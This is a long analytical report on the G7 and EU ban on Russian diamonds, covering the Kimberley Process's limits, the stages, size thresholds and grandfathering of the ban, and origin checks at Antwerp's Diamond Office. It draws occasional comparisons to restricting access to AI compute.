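# The G7 ban on Russian diamonds and what it shows about excluding an actor from AI computing power

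## The diamond trade, the Kimberley Process and why it could not exclude Russia

In December 2023 the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union agreed to close their markets to Russian diamonds. Russia, which mines more diamonds than any other country, had been waging a full-scale war against Ukraine since February 2022. The ban operates outside the Kimberley Process (KP), the scheme that has regulated international trade in rough (uncut) diamonds since 2003. Russia, the EU and every G7 state are all members of the KP, which does not cover polished diamonds.

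Governments that want to keep an actor away from compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, must choose between seeking rules that bind every state and acting with a smaller group that controls enough of the trade. The G7 faced a similar choice over Russian diamonds. It chose the smaller group because the Kimberley Process, the scheme that included everyone, could not even discuss the problem.

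### From the mine to the jeweller

Twenty countries reported diamond production for 2025 in the KP's *Global Summary*. The value per carat (0.2 grams) varied widely that year, averaging $5 for diamonds from the Democratic Republic of Congo, $86 for those from Russia and $344 for those from Namibia. Industrial mines produce most of the volume, and artisanal diggers produce perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, according to an estimate that IPIS, a Belgian research institute, cites in *G7 targets Russian diamonds* (2023).

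Mining companies sort their rough diamonds by size, shape, colour and quality and sell them in parcels to traders, mainly in Antwerp and Dubai. The traders split the parcels, sort them again and combine stones from different mines to suit particular buyers. A shipment of rough diamonds from more than one mining country is called a mixed-origin parcel. According to the KP's *Annual Global Summary* (2026), the world's mines produced 98.8 million carats in 2025, while KP members exported 264 million carats of rough diamonds to one another. Leaving aside changes in stocks, a stone crosses a border between two and three times on average before it is cut.

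Dubai is now a larger hub than Antwerp, which is the EU's only big market for rough diamonds. In 2021, the last full year before the invasion, the EU imported $10.4 billion worth of rough diamonds and the United Arab Emirates imported $9.6 billion, according to the KP's summary for that year. In 2025, the EU imported $3.5 billion and the UAE $7.2 billion. Antwerp's trade was already shrinking relative to Dubai's before any ban, so the shift has more than one cause.

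Most stones then go to India, which cuts and polishes more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds. The industry there directly employs over a million people, as the news agency IANS reported in *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). The polished diamonds then go to jewellery makers and shops, and the United States is the biggest consumer market. By this stage the paperwork usually no longer shows the country where a stone was mined. IPIS notes that a jeweller can rarely tell a customer where a diamond comes from. American sanctions at first treated a Russian stone cut in India as Indian.

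Russia produced 31.5 million carats in 2025, worth $2.72 billion. That was 32 per cent of the world's output by volume and just under 30 per cent by value. In 2021 its share by volume was almost the same, at 33 per cent, but its share by value was only 20 per cent, well behind Botswana's. The share by value rose mainly because the output of all other countries together fell from about $10.3 billion to $6.5 billion. Russia's own output was worth $2.64 billion in 2021, so it hardly changed. Russia has now led the world by value for three years running, as the trade publication Rapaport reported in *Russia Largest Rough Producer by Value in 2025 for Third Year* (2026). It kept its lead in 2025 even though its main producer paused work at several deposits that year to save money.

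That producer is Alrosa, which mines over 90 per cent of Russia's diamonds. The Russian Federation owns one third of the company, and the Siberian republic of Sakha (Yakutia), where it mines, owns another third, so its dividends as well as its taxes go to government budgets. The sums are modest compared with Russia's other exports. IPIS puts Alrosa's revenue for the first half of 2023 at 188 billion roubles (about €1.9 billion), while oil and gas brought in 740 billion roubles in September of that year alone. Alrosa has also had a more direct link to the military. According to IPIS's *A tale of two diamond certification schemes* (2024), Alrosa wrote openly in its newsletters for years that it sponsored a submarine in the Black Sea fleet. During those years it also sat on the boards of the main industry associations.

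### What a KP certificate attests

The Kimberley Process (KP) was a response to the civil wars of the 1990s in Angola, Sierra Leone, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where rebel groups sold diamonds to buy arms. Governments, the diamond industry and campaigning organisations began talks in 2000 and had a working scheme in 2003. It now has 60 participants representing 86 states, because the EU's 27 members count as one.

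The central document of the Kimberley Process (KP) is its certificate. When rough diamonds leave a member country, the government seals them in a tamper-proof container and issues a certificate declaring the shipment free of conflict diamonds. The importing member checks for the certificate at the border. According to the KP's FAQ, members may trade rough diamonds only with one another. The scheme was meant to give members control over every rough diamond that enters this trade. The ban on trading with outsiders also gives countries a strong reason to join, because a producing country that stays out loses lawful access to nearly every cutter and trader in the world, and a trading country loses its supply.

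The certificate's omissions matter more for Russia. It covers a single shipment and does not track the stones as they change hands. A certificate for a mixed-origin parcel does not have to link any stone to a mine, and according to IPIS, such certificates accompanied more than 65 per cent of the rough diamonds traded worldwide by volume in 2023. The exporting government issues the certificate, and other members check that government's work only through periodic peer reviews, which IPIS considers too lenient to hold anyone to account.

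The KP's definition of conflict diamonds also leaves out Russia's. It covers rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments, but not diamonds that a government uses to fund its own war. Alrosa is controlled by a recognised state, so its diamonds fall outside the definition however the Kremlin spends the revenue, and certificates that call them conflict-free are correct on the KP's terms. Russia issued 1,337 such certificates for its exports in 2025.

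### Why one member can stop a change

All participants must agree to change the definition. Under the KP's founding text, the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008 text), participants reach decisions by consensus. If consensus proves impossible, the Chair holds consultations, but the text does not provide for a vote. In practice, any participant can keep the existing rule in place by objecting throughout the consultations. Industry and civil society attend as observers and have no say in the decision. The meetings are confidential, so an objecting government does not always have to acknowledge its objection publicly.

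The KP's *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003) also let any single participant block a special session. A session requested by one participant took place only if a third of the participants supported it and none opposed it within fourteen working days. The members updated their rules in 2021. The KP's list of working groups shows Russia as chair of the committee on rules and procedures, a post it has held since 2007, with China as vice-chair. This structure makes the scheme hard to change, and the KP would have needed Russia's consent to declare Russian diamonds tainted.

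Judging by the record of the meetings since 2022, a Russian veto explains only part of the failure.

### The plenaries from 2022 to 2026

Members had been arguing over the definition before the invasion. A three-year review came close to agreeing a new text but collapsed at the 2019 plenary in New Delhi, according to *WDC Chief*, a December 2026 report by the trade outlet IDEX Online. In Gaborone in 2022, during the first year of the war, the president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry in the KP, told delegates that another failure was "not an option", but they again failed to agree.

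IPIS reports that objections kept Western governments from putting the war on the agenda of any KP meeting from the invasion to early 2024. It does not name the objectors, but it describes the Western governments as isolated on the issue. At the November 2023 plenary, weeks before the G7 ban, the African Diamond Producers Association (ADPA), a body of African producing states, accused the G7 of holding the KP hostage over geopolitics.

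The KP could still reach consensus when no large bloc felt threatened. At its Dubai plenary in November 2024, it admitted Uzbekistan and readmitted the Central African Republic.

The best chance of a new definition of conflict diamonds came in May 2025, when the African Diamond Producers Association (ADPA) proposed extending it to violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies and other non-state actors. The proposal also covered armed conflict and widespread violence more generally, and recognised mining communities as people the KP should protect. It could have covered Russia's Wagner mercenaries, who have exploited the diamond trade in the Central African Republic, but it would not have covered Alrosa or the Russian army.

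At the Dubai plenary of 17 to 21 November 2025, the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected the African text because it left out violence by "state actors". The American trade magazine JCK lists them in *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025). Japan expressed no opinion, and the United States did not attend, even online. The plenary's Emirati chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem, counted 30 countries in favour, including every African state present, and blamed a "very small minority" for the outcome.

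So the states that formally blocked the 2025 reform were mostly the ones that had sought reform for years. They had serious reasons. Government soldiers and police have committed violence in diamond fields, and Jaff Bamenjo, head of the KP's Civil Society Coalition, told JCK that leaving them out would lower the standard. But many participants believed that the EU had insisted on the phrase because of Ukraine. The EU did not answer JCK's question about this. In its public statement after the plenary, it said that proceeds from rough diamonds must never fund conflicts "of any kind", and that the term "conflict diamonds" must also cover stones associated with armed conflict or with systematic or widespread violence by state actors. At the UN General Assembly in April 2026, the EU regretted both the narrow definition and the KP's failure to address the effects of Russia's aggression on the diamond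 trade. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, thought the attempt was bound to fail from the start because the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that still certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free.

The opposition to "state actors" was just as firm. African producers argued that the phrase would politicise the KP and infringe their sovereignty, and IPIS had found earlier that a large majority of members immediately blocked any proposal to cover abuses by governments. So Russia hardly needed to use its own veto, and JCK does not name it among the states that blocked proposals in Dubai. The Civil Society Coalition said that every proposal had been opposed and declined to blame one faction.

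The dispute spread to matters unrelated to the definition, and the plenary could not agree on a chair for 2026. Israel had already vetoed Qatar, Zimbabwe withdrew its offer at the last minute, and South Africa objected to the United Arab Emirates chairing for another year. India eventually took the post.

A year later, in New Delhi, the result was the same. On the opening day, 30 November 2026, the new president of the World Diamond Council, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked for an immediate decision instead of another round of review. But Russia's deputy finance minister, Alexei Moiseev, said the plenary would not discuss the definition at all, in remarks carried by the Russian parliament's newspaper, *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026). He argued that the 2003 text had proved effective because hardly any diamonds without a KP certificate remain on the market. This argument is circular, because the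 certificate attests only to what the definition covers, so a near-perfect rate of certification cannot show that the definition covers enough.

The meeting closed on 4 December without agreement on a new definition of conflict diamonds. Participants could not agree on "whether to even acknowledge concerns" about diamonds financing Russia's war, according to the Civil Society Coalition's closing assessment, quoted in IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. VanderLinden did not say who had prevented agreement this time. According to the Indian Commerce Ministry's account in IANS's report on the closing (2026), the plenary adopted a funding mechanism for the secretariat, the secretariat's 2027 budget and a rule for continuity of leadership when there is no vice-chair, and chose Armenia to chair the scheme in 2028. Ghana, the chair for 2027, will take over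 the unresolved question of the definition.

### Reform, expulsion or another forum

The KP is a universal scheme, an arrangement open to all states in a trade, whose rules bind all of them and usually need unanimous consent. A government that wants such a scheme to exclude a member can try to change the rules, try to remove the member, or act outside the scheme.

There have long been proposals to change the KP's rules. Ian Smillie, a former KP insider, suggested in *Paddles for Kimberley* that participants should seek consensus and, where they cannot find it, decide by simple majority, with a 75 per cent majority for certain listed matters. This would have ended the single-member veto, but it probably would not have helped the G7. If the chair's count in Dubai was right, half of the KP's entire membership supported the African wording, while a large majority has opposed the Western demand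 to include state actors. Majority voting might well have produced a broader definition that still did not count Alrosa's stones as conflict diamonds. Adopting the new voting rule would also have required consensus. Even a definition that covered state actors would have been hard to apply to Russia, because the exporting government issues the certificates. Russia would have had to declare its own stones conflict diamonds, or the other members would have had to agree, again by consensus, to overrule it.

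The KP's suspension of the Central African Republic is a partial precedent for expelling Russia. The KP suspended the country because fighting had left it unable to meet the scheme's minimum requirements and made extra checks on the ground unfeasible. In the disputes of 2022 to 2026, by contrast, nobody based the case against Russia on lax export controls; they objected to how the state uses its diamond revenue. Nor did suspension work especially well against a small, weak producer. By early 2024, with part of the embargo still in force, IPIS doubted that it kept the country's conflict diamonds from consumers and thought that it encouraged smuggling. Russia, with a third of world output, would have had far more stones to slip into mixed-origin parcels and more allies among KP members to oppose its expulsion.

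The G7 could also have left the KP, but the bar on trade with outsiders would then have applied to the G7 and cut Antwerp off from African rough diamonds. IPIS adds that the Western governments were already diplomatically isolated and that leaving would have isolated them further.

The G7 states stayed in the Kimberley Process (KP) and acted alongside it. KP membership makes a country eligible to trade with the other members but does not oblige them to buy from it, so G7 states could keep recognising Russia's certificates inside the KP while refusing its diamonds at their own borders. A group of states that together refuse to buy a good from an excluded actor is an importers' coalition. This one had the American consumer market and the trading hub at Antwerp, neither of which depended on anyone else's consent. IPIS thinks that revenue alone would not have justified the effort. Western governments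 were also uncomfortable helping to run a scheme that cleared Russian stones, and jewellery brands were promising customers that their diamonds were not Russian without being able to prove it. European voters, meanwhile, were paying more for sanctioned necessities while diamonds, a luxury, were not sanctioned.

The equivalent for compute would more likely be a suppliers' coalition, a group of states that together refuse to sell a good to an excluded actor. Importers try to reduce the excluded actor's income, and it responds by looking for other buyers, whereas suppliers try to limit what it can obtain, and it looks for other sellers or tries to make the good itself.

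## Setting the scope of the ban: stages, sizes and exemptions

Once the G7 governments had decided to act outside the Kimberley Process, they had to settle which diamonds to ban. The United States had already tried the simplest answer on 11 March 2022, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14068, which banned imports of Russian non-industrial diamonds, meaning those fit for jewellery rather than for drills and saws. The ban relied on a customs rule called substantial transformation, under which a good counts as a product of the last country to change it fundamentally. Cutting and polishing count as such a change, so a diamond mined in Siberia and polished in India entered the United States as an Indian product. *The G7's Long-Awaited Statement on Russian Diamonds Is Here* (2023), from the American trade magazine National Jeweler, describes this as how Russian diamonds kept reaching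 American shops.

The order banned rough diamonds from Russia and the few that Russian factories polish themselves, but it exempted stones cut in India. Because India cuts most of the world's diamonds, including most of those American jewellers buy, the exemption covered more stones than the ban.

Biden closed the gap in law on 22 December 2023 with Executive Order 14114. U.S. Customs and Border Protection told importers that the ban now covered diamonds mined in Russia even if they were later transformed in another country. The order also covered Russian fish and seafood, which had been entering the United States the same way.

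### Why the EU waited for the G7

The EU banned lab-grown diamonds from Russia in October 2022 but left loose natural stones out of its first eleven sanctions packages. National Jeweler attributes the omission to objections from Belgium, home of the Antwerp market. EU sanctions need the consent of every member government, so Belgium could block a ban, much as a single member can block decisions in the Kimberley Process, but in this case other governments could satisfy the objection.

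Belgium had a reasonable commercial case. According to the European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025), a set of official answers for importers, Russia earned an estimated €4 billion a year from diamonds, including about €1.5 billion from EU imports. (The total looks high, since the KP valued Russia's rough output in 2021 at $2.64 billion, though sales from stock and of polished stones may explain part of the difference.) If the EU had acted alone, Alrosa could have sold the same stones in Dubai, Indian factories could have cut them, and jewellers in New York and Paris could have kept buying them. Antwerp would have lost business with little harm to Russia. The Commission gives essentially this reason for acting with the G7, saying that a ban works only if the countries that make up most of the world's retail diamond market adopt it.

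*Ban on diamond imports to the EU*, a commentary from OSW, a Warsaw think tank that studies Russia and eastern Europe, treats the agreement as a political victory and as proof that member states could still put common goals ahead of their own interests. That seems a little generous, because Belgium gave up a good deal but on different terms from those it had been resisting. By December 2023 the other large consumer markets were also closing to Russian diamonds, and the EU then made Antwerp its only office for verifying rough diamonds.

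### What the leaders committed themselves to

In February and May 2023, the G7 leaders promised to work on the problem, and they made specific commitments in their statement of 6 December (G7, 2023). Every member agreed to restrict imports of non-industrial diamonds "mined, processed, or produced in Russia" by 1 January 2024. The statement set a less firm date for phased restrictions on Russian diamonds processed in third countries, "targeting" 1 March. Members that import large quantities of rough diamonds also promised a system for verifying and certifying them by 1 September 2024, a task that in practice fell mainly to Belgium. The leaders said they would keep consulting the countries that mine and cut diamonds.

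The diamond passage in the leaders' text contains no size thresholds and does not mention synthetic stones or jewellery. The Commission announced the extension to lab-grown diamonds, jewellery and watches twelve days later. Rapaport's *G7 Members Confirm Bans on Russian Diamonds* noted at the time that the leaders' text lacked this detail.

A statement of this kind is a political promise, which each member had to turn into its own law. This let the coalition act quickly, because members did not need a common legal text and could not veto each other's rules. It also meant the bans could differ, and a member could postpone a stage if the others did not follow.

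### The stages and the laws behind them

The EU's rules are in Article 3p of Regulation 833/2014, its main regulation on trade with Russia. The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, added the article on 18 December 2023 through Regulation 2023/2878, part of the twelfth sanctions package. It has since amended the article through Regulation 2024/1745 in June 2024, Regulation 2025/395 in February 2025 and *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* in April 2026.

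On 8 February 2024, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) used its *Prohibitions Related to Imports of Certain Categories of Diamonds* (2024) to set the sizes and dates for stones cut abroad. In Britain, ministers amended *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* to add a direct ban from January 2024 and then a ban on stones processed elsewhere. The UK government's *Guidance on third country processed Russian diamonds measures* gives the same dates and sizes as the American rules. British law avoids the argument over what counts as a transformation by defining a diamond as "processed" if anyone has altered it or put it through any operation.

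Canada announced its direct ban, which included diamond jewellery, on the day of the leaders' statement (Global Affairs Canada, *Minister Joly announces ban on direct import of Russian diamonds*, 2023). It legislates through its Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations. Japan, which held the G7 presidency in 2023, restricts Russian imports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

| Stage | Start date | What it covers | Main legal acts |
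|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imports | 1 January 2024 (United States: 11 March 2022) | Diamonds of any size that originate in Russia; in the EU also synthetic diamonds (under a separate ban since October 2022), diamond jewellery and goods of any origin that have passed through Russia | EU: Article 3p(1) and (2). US: Executive Order 14068. UK: regulation 46Z16J onwards. Canada and Japan: national sanctions law |
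| Stones of 1 carat and above cut in third countries | 1 March 2024 | Natural diamonds mined in Russia, whichever country cut them | EU: Article 3p(3). US: OFAC determination of 8 February 2024. UK: regulations 46Z16Q and 46Z16R |
| Stones of 0.5 carat and above cut in third countries | 1 September 2024 | As above; in the EU also synthetic diamonds made in Russia | EU: Article 3p(4). US and UK: as above |
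| Jewellery made in third countries | EU: planned for 1 September 2024, now postponed without a date | Jewellery and watches containing Russian diamonds of 0.5 carat and above | EU: Article 3p(4), not yet in force |

The direct ban has no minimum size. The EU bans a 0.3-carat Russian rough stone even if it reaches Antwerp through Dubai, because sorting and reselling do not transform it into a non-Russian good. But importers have to supply evidence of mining origin only for stones of 0.5 carat or more, so the ban on smaller rough stones has no matching origin check.

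### What the size threshold lets through

Tracing a diamond costs roughly the same whether it is large or small, but its value rises steeply with its weight. Small polished stones travel in parcels of hundreds or thousands, and keeping a separate record for each could cost more than some of them are worth. A size threshold focuses the effort on the most valuable stones. It also spares honest traders in cheap diamonds, many of them small Indian firms, a burden that might have turned them against the ban.

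The trouble is that the threshold applies to a diamond's weight at import, regardless of what the stone weighed when it left the mine. The European Commission applies it to both rough and polished diamonds as they enter the EU. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) likewise specifies that a Russian stone cut in a third country falls under the American ban if it meets the threshold "at the time of importation".

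The EU bans a 1-carat Russian rough diamond if a trader sends it to Antwerp uncut. But if a cutter in India first turns it into a 0.45-carat polished stone, it falls outside the indirect ban and may enter both the EU and the United States. Alrosa has made the sale in either case. A weight loss of 55 per cent is not unusual, since cutting commonly removes about half the weight of a rough diamond and often more.

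At that rate of loss, the polished threshold of 0.5 carat exempts every Russian rough stone of up to about 1.1 carats, if someone cuts it outside Russia first. The threshold for rough diamonds is also 0.5 carat, but it is more than twice as strict, because a rough stone of that size would yield a polished one of less than a quarter of a carat. During the first stage, from March to August 2024, the threshold was 1 carat, so a Russian rough stone of 2.2 carats could have passed in the same way.

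The drafters could hardly have used the rough stone's weight instead, because a customs officer can weigh a polished stone but cannot reliably tell from it how heavy the rough was. They could have set a lower threshold for polished stones than for rough ones, say 0.25 carat against 0.5. This would have treated the two routes more evenly, but it would also have brought far more stones, and far cheaper ones, into the system.

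It is hard to say how much of Russia's production escapes the ban through this gap, because the KP's production statistics give carats and dollars but not stone sizes. Russia's average value per carat, a quarter of Namibia's, fits a production with many small stones, but colour and quality also affect the price, so the average is weak evidence of stone size. The gap must matter most for stones that would finish just above the line. A cutter who could get 0.52 carat from a Russian stone can cut it to 0.49 instead, and whether that pays depends on how much more buyers in G7 markets will pay for a stone they may legally import. Export controls that define restricted AI chips by a performance figure create a similar incentive to design chips just below it.

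### Jewellery, the largest gap in the EU's ban

The EU originally planned to apply the 0.5-carat rule to finished jewellery as well. The European Commission's *EU adopts 12th package of sanctions against Russia* (2023) gave 1 September 2024 as the start date. In June 2024, the Council postponed the measure. It made any new date depend on action within the G7, and the Council would have to set that date through another regulation. The April 2026 amendment did not change this arrangement.

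A loose 1-carat Russian diamond polished in India therefore cannot lawfully enter the EU, but the same diamond can if a workshop outside Russia has first set it in a ring. This gap has no size limit, so it also covers the large stones that the rest of the ban mainly targets. It also puts European jewellery makers at a disadvantage, because they must show that the loose stones they import are not Russian, while competitors who import finished rings do not have to show this for the stones in them.

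There were practical reasons for the delay. Baker McKenzie's *European Union*, a law firm's note to clients, put the EU's 2022 imports of the kinds of goods under the direct ban at about €1.4 billion, and of those under the indirect ban at about €22.2 billion. The second figure includes jewellery and watches from around the world, most of which have no connection with Russia. Checking them would have meant asking thousands of importers about stones already in settings, which are hard to weigh and even harder to trace. If the EU had acted alone, it would also have repeated, on a small scale, the mistake Belgium had warned against with loose stones.

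The American rules on jewellery depend on where the piece comes from, not where its stones come from. OFAC's *Prohibitions Related to Imports of Diamond Jewelry and Unsorted Diamonds* covers jewellery of Russian origin and jewellery exported from Russia. A bracelet made in Russia is covered even if every diamond in it comes from Botswana.

The EU also allows travellers to bring in jewellery with Russian diamonds for their own use or that of close family, as long as they do not intend to sell it. This exemption probably weakens the ban very little, because a mining company could not move much of its output through personal jewellery.

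### Phasing and the months of notice

The stages gave the authorities time to build a checking system and the trade time to sell or finish what it had already bought. Starting with the larger stones made sense because there are fewer of them and each is worth more.

But the dates also gave Alrosa and its customers advance warning. They had twelve weeks between the leaders' statement and the ban on stones of 1 carat and above, and almost nine months before the limit fell to 0.5 carat. Throughout that time a dealer in Dubai or India could buy Russian rough, and as it turned out, stones that had left Russia before the relevant date could keep their access to G7 markets. Although phasing and the exemption for old stock each look moderate, together they rewarded early buying.

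The EU also postponed its requirement for full traceability of polished diamonds, from September 2024 to March 2025 and then to January 2026. In December 2025 the Commission told importers that ordinary documents would be enough for the time being, because requirements still differed too much between countries. The obligation took effect on 24 April 2026 in the form of a due diligence statement, the importer's signed declaration that the stones are not Russian. Until then, the ban on polished stones was in force without the evidence its designers had thought necessary to apply it.

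### Old stones and how to prove their age

Grandfathering exempts stones that were already outside Russia before the relevant stage of the ban began. The argument for it is strong, because Russia was usually paid for such stones long ago. Refusing them takes no money from the Russian budget and leaves the loss with an Indian polisher or an Antwerp dealer who bought them lawfully. But governments were slow to adopt the exemption. The EU did so in June 2024, almost four months after the first restrictions on stones cut abroad. Locke Lord's *OFAC New General Licenses and FAQs* (2024) records that OFAC issued the first American licences, one for loose diamonds and one for jewellery, on 23 August 2024.

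Under the EU's clause, if a stone was in the EU before the deadline and was later exported, the importer must document that it was physically there. For a rough stone in a third country, the importer must show that it entered that country before the deadline. For a polished stone, the Commission asks for evidence that it was finished by then. Stock held in Russia never qualifies. Elsewhere, the clause covers stones of unknown origin as well as those known to be Russian, which is sensible because few old parcels have a record of the mine.

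Owners can register their stock with the Diamond Office in Antwerp to make it easier to prove the stones' age later. Officials there inspect the stones before export and issue a "GF" number, which the owner can use when bringing them back into the EU. Registration is voluntary. The number is not a G7 certificate, since it is evidence of a stone's age and not that the stone came from outside Russia.

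The American exemption is a temporary licence that OFAC has renewed twice. The current version, OFAC's *General License No. 104B* (2026), dates from 26 August 2026 and runs until 1 September 2027. It admits diamonds of 1 carat or more that were physically outside Russia before 1 March 2024, and those of 0.5 carat or more that were outside before 1 September 2024, provided they have not been exported from Russia since. A note in the licence keeps the ban on goods "of Russian Federation origin". For customs purposes, an uncut Russian stone is still of Russian origin, so the licence mainly helps stones already polished in a third country.

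The date of purchase does not matter under the licence, although trade reports often describe the test differently. JCK, writing about the previous version, reported that the stones had to have been purchased before the deadlines. A dealer who buys an old Russian stone today can use the licence if the stone has been in India since 2023. A dealer who paid for 1-carat stones in February 2024 cannot use it if they were still in Siberia that April.

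The American rule is also looser than the European one in a way that affects Indian factories. Suppose a Russian rough stone was in India in February 2024, and a cutter finished it that May at 1.2 carats. It meets the American test because it had left Russia in time, but on the Commission's wording it fails the European test because it was not yet polished when the ban began. Rapaport's *US Extends Deadline for Importing 'Grandfathered' Russian Diamonds* confirms that OFAC had in mind rough that importers had sent to India for cutting.

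The exemption is weak because old and new diamonds look the same. According to JCK, American importers can in most cases certify for themselves that their stones qualify. The Jewelers Vigilance Committee, an industry body that advises on compliance, warns that customs officers may ask for proof, but an importer could use a 2023 invoice for a parcel of similar stones to cover newer ones.

IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* estimates that the eligible stones are probably well below 5 per cent of a year's world supply, but gives no source. If the estimate is about right, exempting these stones directly weakens the ban only slightly. But the stock of pre-ban stones can only shrink as jewellers sell them, and the licence has outlasted its first deadline by two and a half years, so importers' claims under it should be falling each year. If they are not, newer stones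 are probably entering under old dates. A yearly count of the carats imported under the licence would be an easy way to check.

### The justification in trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not normally ban one another's goods. A WTO waiver for the Kimberley Process lets its members refuse rough diamonds from countries outside the scheme, but Russia is a member, and the waiver does not cover polished stones. The EU bases its sanctions on Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council restrict trade with countries outside the EU. The preamble to the April 2026 regulation cites no WTO rule.

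The relevant defence is the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It allows a state to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The G7 states and the EU invoked those interests in a joint statement at the WTO in March 2022 on their trade measures against Russia. Russia would find it awkward to contest the argument, because in 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's own use of the exception to restrict Ukrainian goods in transit.

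India might have a better case, because the ban on stones cut in third countries stops goods that customs law treats as Indian, and India is not a party to the war. Article XXI does not limit a state to measures against its adversary's goods. But the 2019 panel expected a plausible connection between the measure and the security interest, and here the connection is the money Alrosa earns from the rough stone before it is cut in India.

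## Checking where rough diamonds were mined

Nobody can reliably tell a Russian rough diamond from a Canadian one by eye, so the ban needed an office to examine the evidence behind each shipment. The EU made the Diamond Office in Antwerp its single verification node, meaning an office authorised to check the origin of rough diamonds for the G7 and issue G7 certificates. It began certifying on 1 March 2024. The Antwerp World Diamond Centre (AWDC), which represents the city's diamond companies, runs the office, and officials from Belgium's economy ministry, FPS Economy, supervise the inspections.

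One office in Antwerp could check origin for nearly all the EU's rough diamond imports because they already went there. The European Commission puts Belgium's share of these imports at 99.99 per cent. Six other European cities, including Idar-Oberstein, Prague and Lisbon, have authorities that check rough diamonds under the Kimberley Process, but they share the remaining 0.01 per cent. Antwerp already had customs officers, valuers and a safe. Its staff were already opening parcels and comparing them with their papers, so the ban added a check on where the stones were mined to an existing inspection.

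### The procedure in Antwerp

Importers must submit natural, non-industrial rough diamonds of 0.5 carat or more. Stones that have only been sawn, split or roughly rounded still count as rough, so sawing a stone in two exempts it only if the pieces fall below 0.5 carat. The April 2026 regulation of the Council of the European Union requires importers to submit the stones "without delay". A parcel that lands in Frankfurt can travel on to Antwerp under customs transit. Germany must make sure it arrives, and the importer pays for the journey.

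Only registered dealers may import diamonds into Belgium. According to FPS Economy's *Registration as a dealer in diamonds and/or synthetic diamonds*, applicants must supply a recent extract from their criminal record, proof of professional competence and a certificate of anti-money-laundering training. Once registered, they declare their stocks to FPS Economy every year.

The importer needs a Kimberley Process (KP) certificate that names the country or countries where the stones were mined. The invoice must give the buyer, the seller, the total weight and value, and the customs code. A packing list shows whether any stone weighs 0.5 carat or more, and an air waybill shows the route. The route matters because the EU also bans diamonds of any origin that have passed through Russia. The importer also signs a declaration on the Diamond Office's own form. Under AWDC's guidance for 2026, evidence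 from electronic tracing systems is optional for rough stones.

AWDC's *Import & Export Procedures for Diamonds in Belgium* (2026) describes how the parcels themselves are handled. Most arrive by air at Zaventem, near Brussels, where a specialised transport firm declares them to customs and takes them, still sealed, to the Diamond Office. Staff lock them in a safe under customs supervision and notify the dealer, who comes in with the invoice. Once the papers are ready, the dealer goes to the expertise room, where an expert opens the parcel and compares the contents with the invoice. If they match, the dealer signs a receipt and leaves with the stones.

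The office charges 0.04 per cent of the value of shipments worth up to €5 million, which comes to €400 for a €1 million parcel. It charges half as much for returning goods, and dealers who present a shipment before 10 a.m. get a 10 per cent discount.

The economy minister accredits the experts, who have passed a proficiency test. FPS Economy requires the dealer to declare the stones' value, weight, "qualification" (roughly, what kind of diamonds they are) and documented origin. The experts then determine the value, weight and qualification themselves. FPS Economy does not list origin among the things they determine, so the office relies on the documents for that.

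*Diamonds may not be forever* (Rose, 2024), a report in the Abu Dhabi paper The National from the first spring of the ban, gives a different impression. It describes highly trained civil servants who check the packages and determine their origin and value "in a matter of minutes". That may be enough time to weigh a parcel, judge its price and read a certificate, but not to establish independently where hundreds of stones were mined. The workload also leaves little time for each shipment. AWDC's *Diamond Office* lists 35 staff, including managers and clerks, and about 85,000 import and export declarations a year, or roughly 340 every working day. The office physically inspects all of these shipments.

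### What the G7 certificate is

If the papers and the parcel satisfy the office, FPS Economy issues a G7 certificate, a 35-digit number that officials enter in box 44 of the import declaration and store in a registry. AWDC's *G7/EU sanctions*, a set of answers for traders, explains that the office issues these numbers only for imports of natural rough diamonds of at least 0.5 carat.

The certificate was optional at first, but under the April 2026 regulation it is a compulsory part of the evidence for rough diamonds, with effect from 1 March 2025. Other G7 countries accept it as evidence that stones are not Russian but may ask for more.

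Each number belongs to an import declaration, which covers a shipment that may hold hundreds of stones. If a dealer divides a certified parcel among five buyers, presumably all five can quote the same number, and so could a sixth who had mixed in other stones. AWDC once told traders that from January 2026 compulsory tracing systems would keep the numbers with the goods from rough to polished, but the EU dropped that requirement. An importer of polished stones can still use the number of the original rough as evidence, but AWDC (2026) told traders in a May notice that there must be a "verifiable link" between the two.

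Rough diamonds that already have a G7 certificate do not have to go through the origin check again if they leave the EU and return. The importer shows the certificate and other evidence that these are the same stones. Ordinary customs and KP checks still apply. Importers elsewhere in the EU benefit more from the exemption than Antwerp dealers do, because they avoid sending the stones to Antwerp a second time. Antwerp dealers must still take theirs to the Diamond Office, as every diamond shipment that enters Belgium from outside the EU has to pass through it.

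### A mixed parcel from Dubai

The KP certificate for mixed-origin parcels used to be the weakest document in the file, because it could be marked "mixed origin" instead of naming the country of mining. Since 1 March 2025 the EU has accepted a KP certificate for rough diamonds of 0.5 carat or more only if it lists every country where the stones were mined, unless the stones already have a G7 certificate or qualify for the exemption for old stock.

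Suppose a dealer in Dubai wants to sell a 1,000-carat parcel of rough diamonds in Antwerp, and every stone is larger than 1 carat. Botswana produced 600 carats of the parcel, Angola 300 and Russia 100. The dealer has sorted the stones by size and colour, so stones from the three countries are mixed together.

In the autumn of 2024, the authorities in Dubai could issue a KP certificate that accurately gave the origin of a parcel containing Russian diamonds as "mixed". The EU already banned Russian diamonds, and importers had to supply further evidence of where a parcel came from, but this evidence consisted of invoices and signed declarations from the diamond trade itself. If a dealer left Russia out of those papers, the KP certificate did not contradict them.

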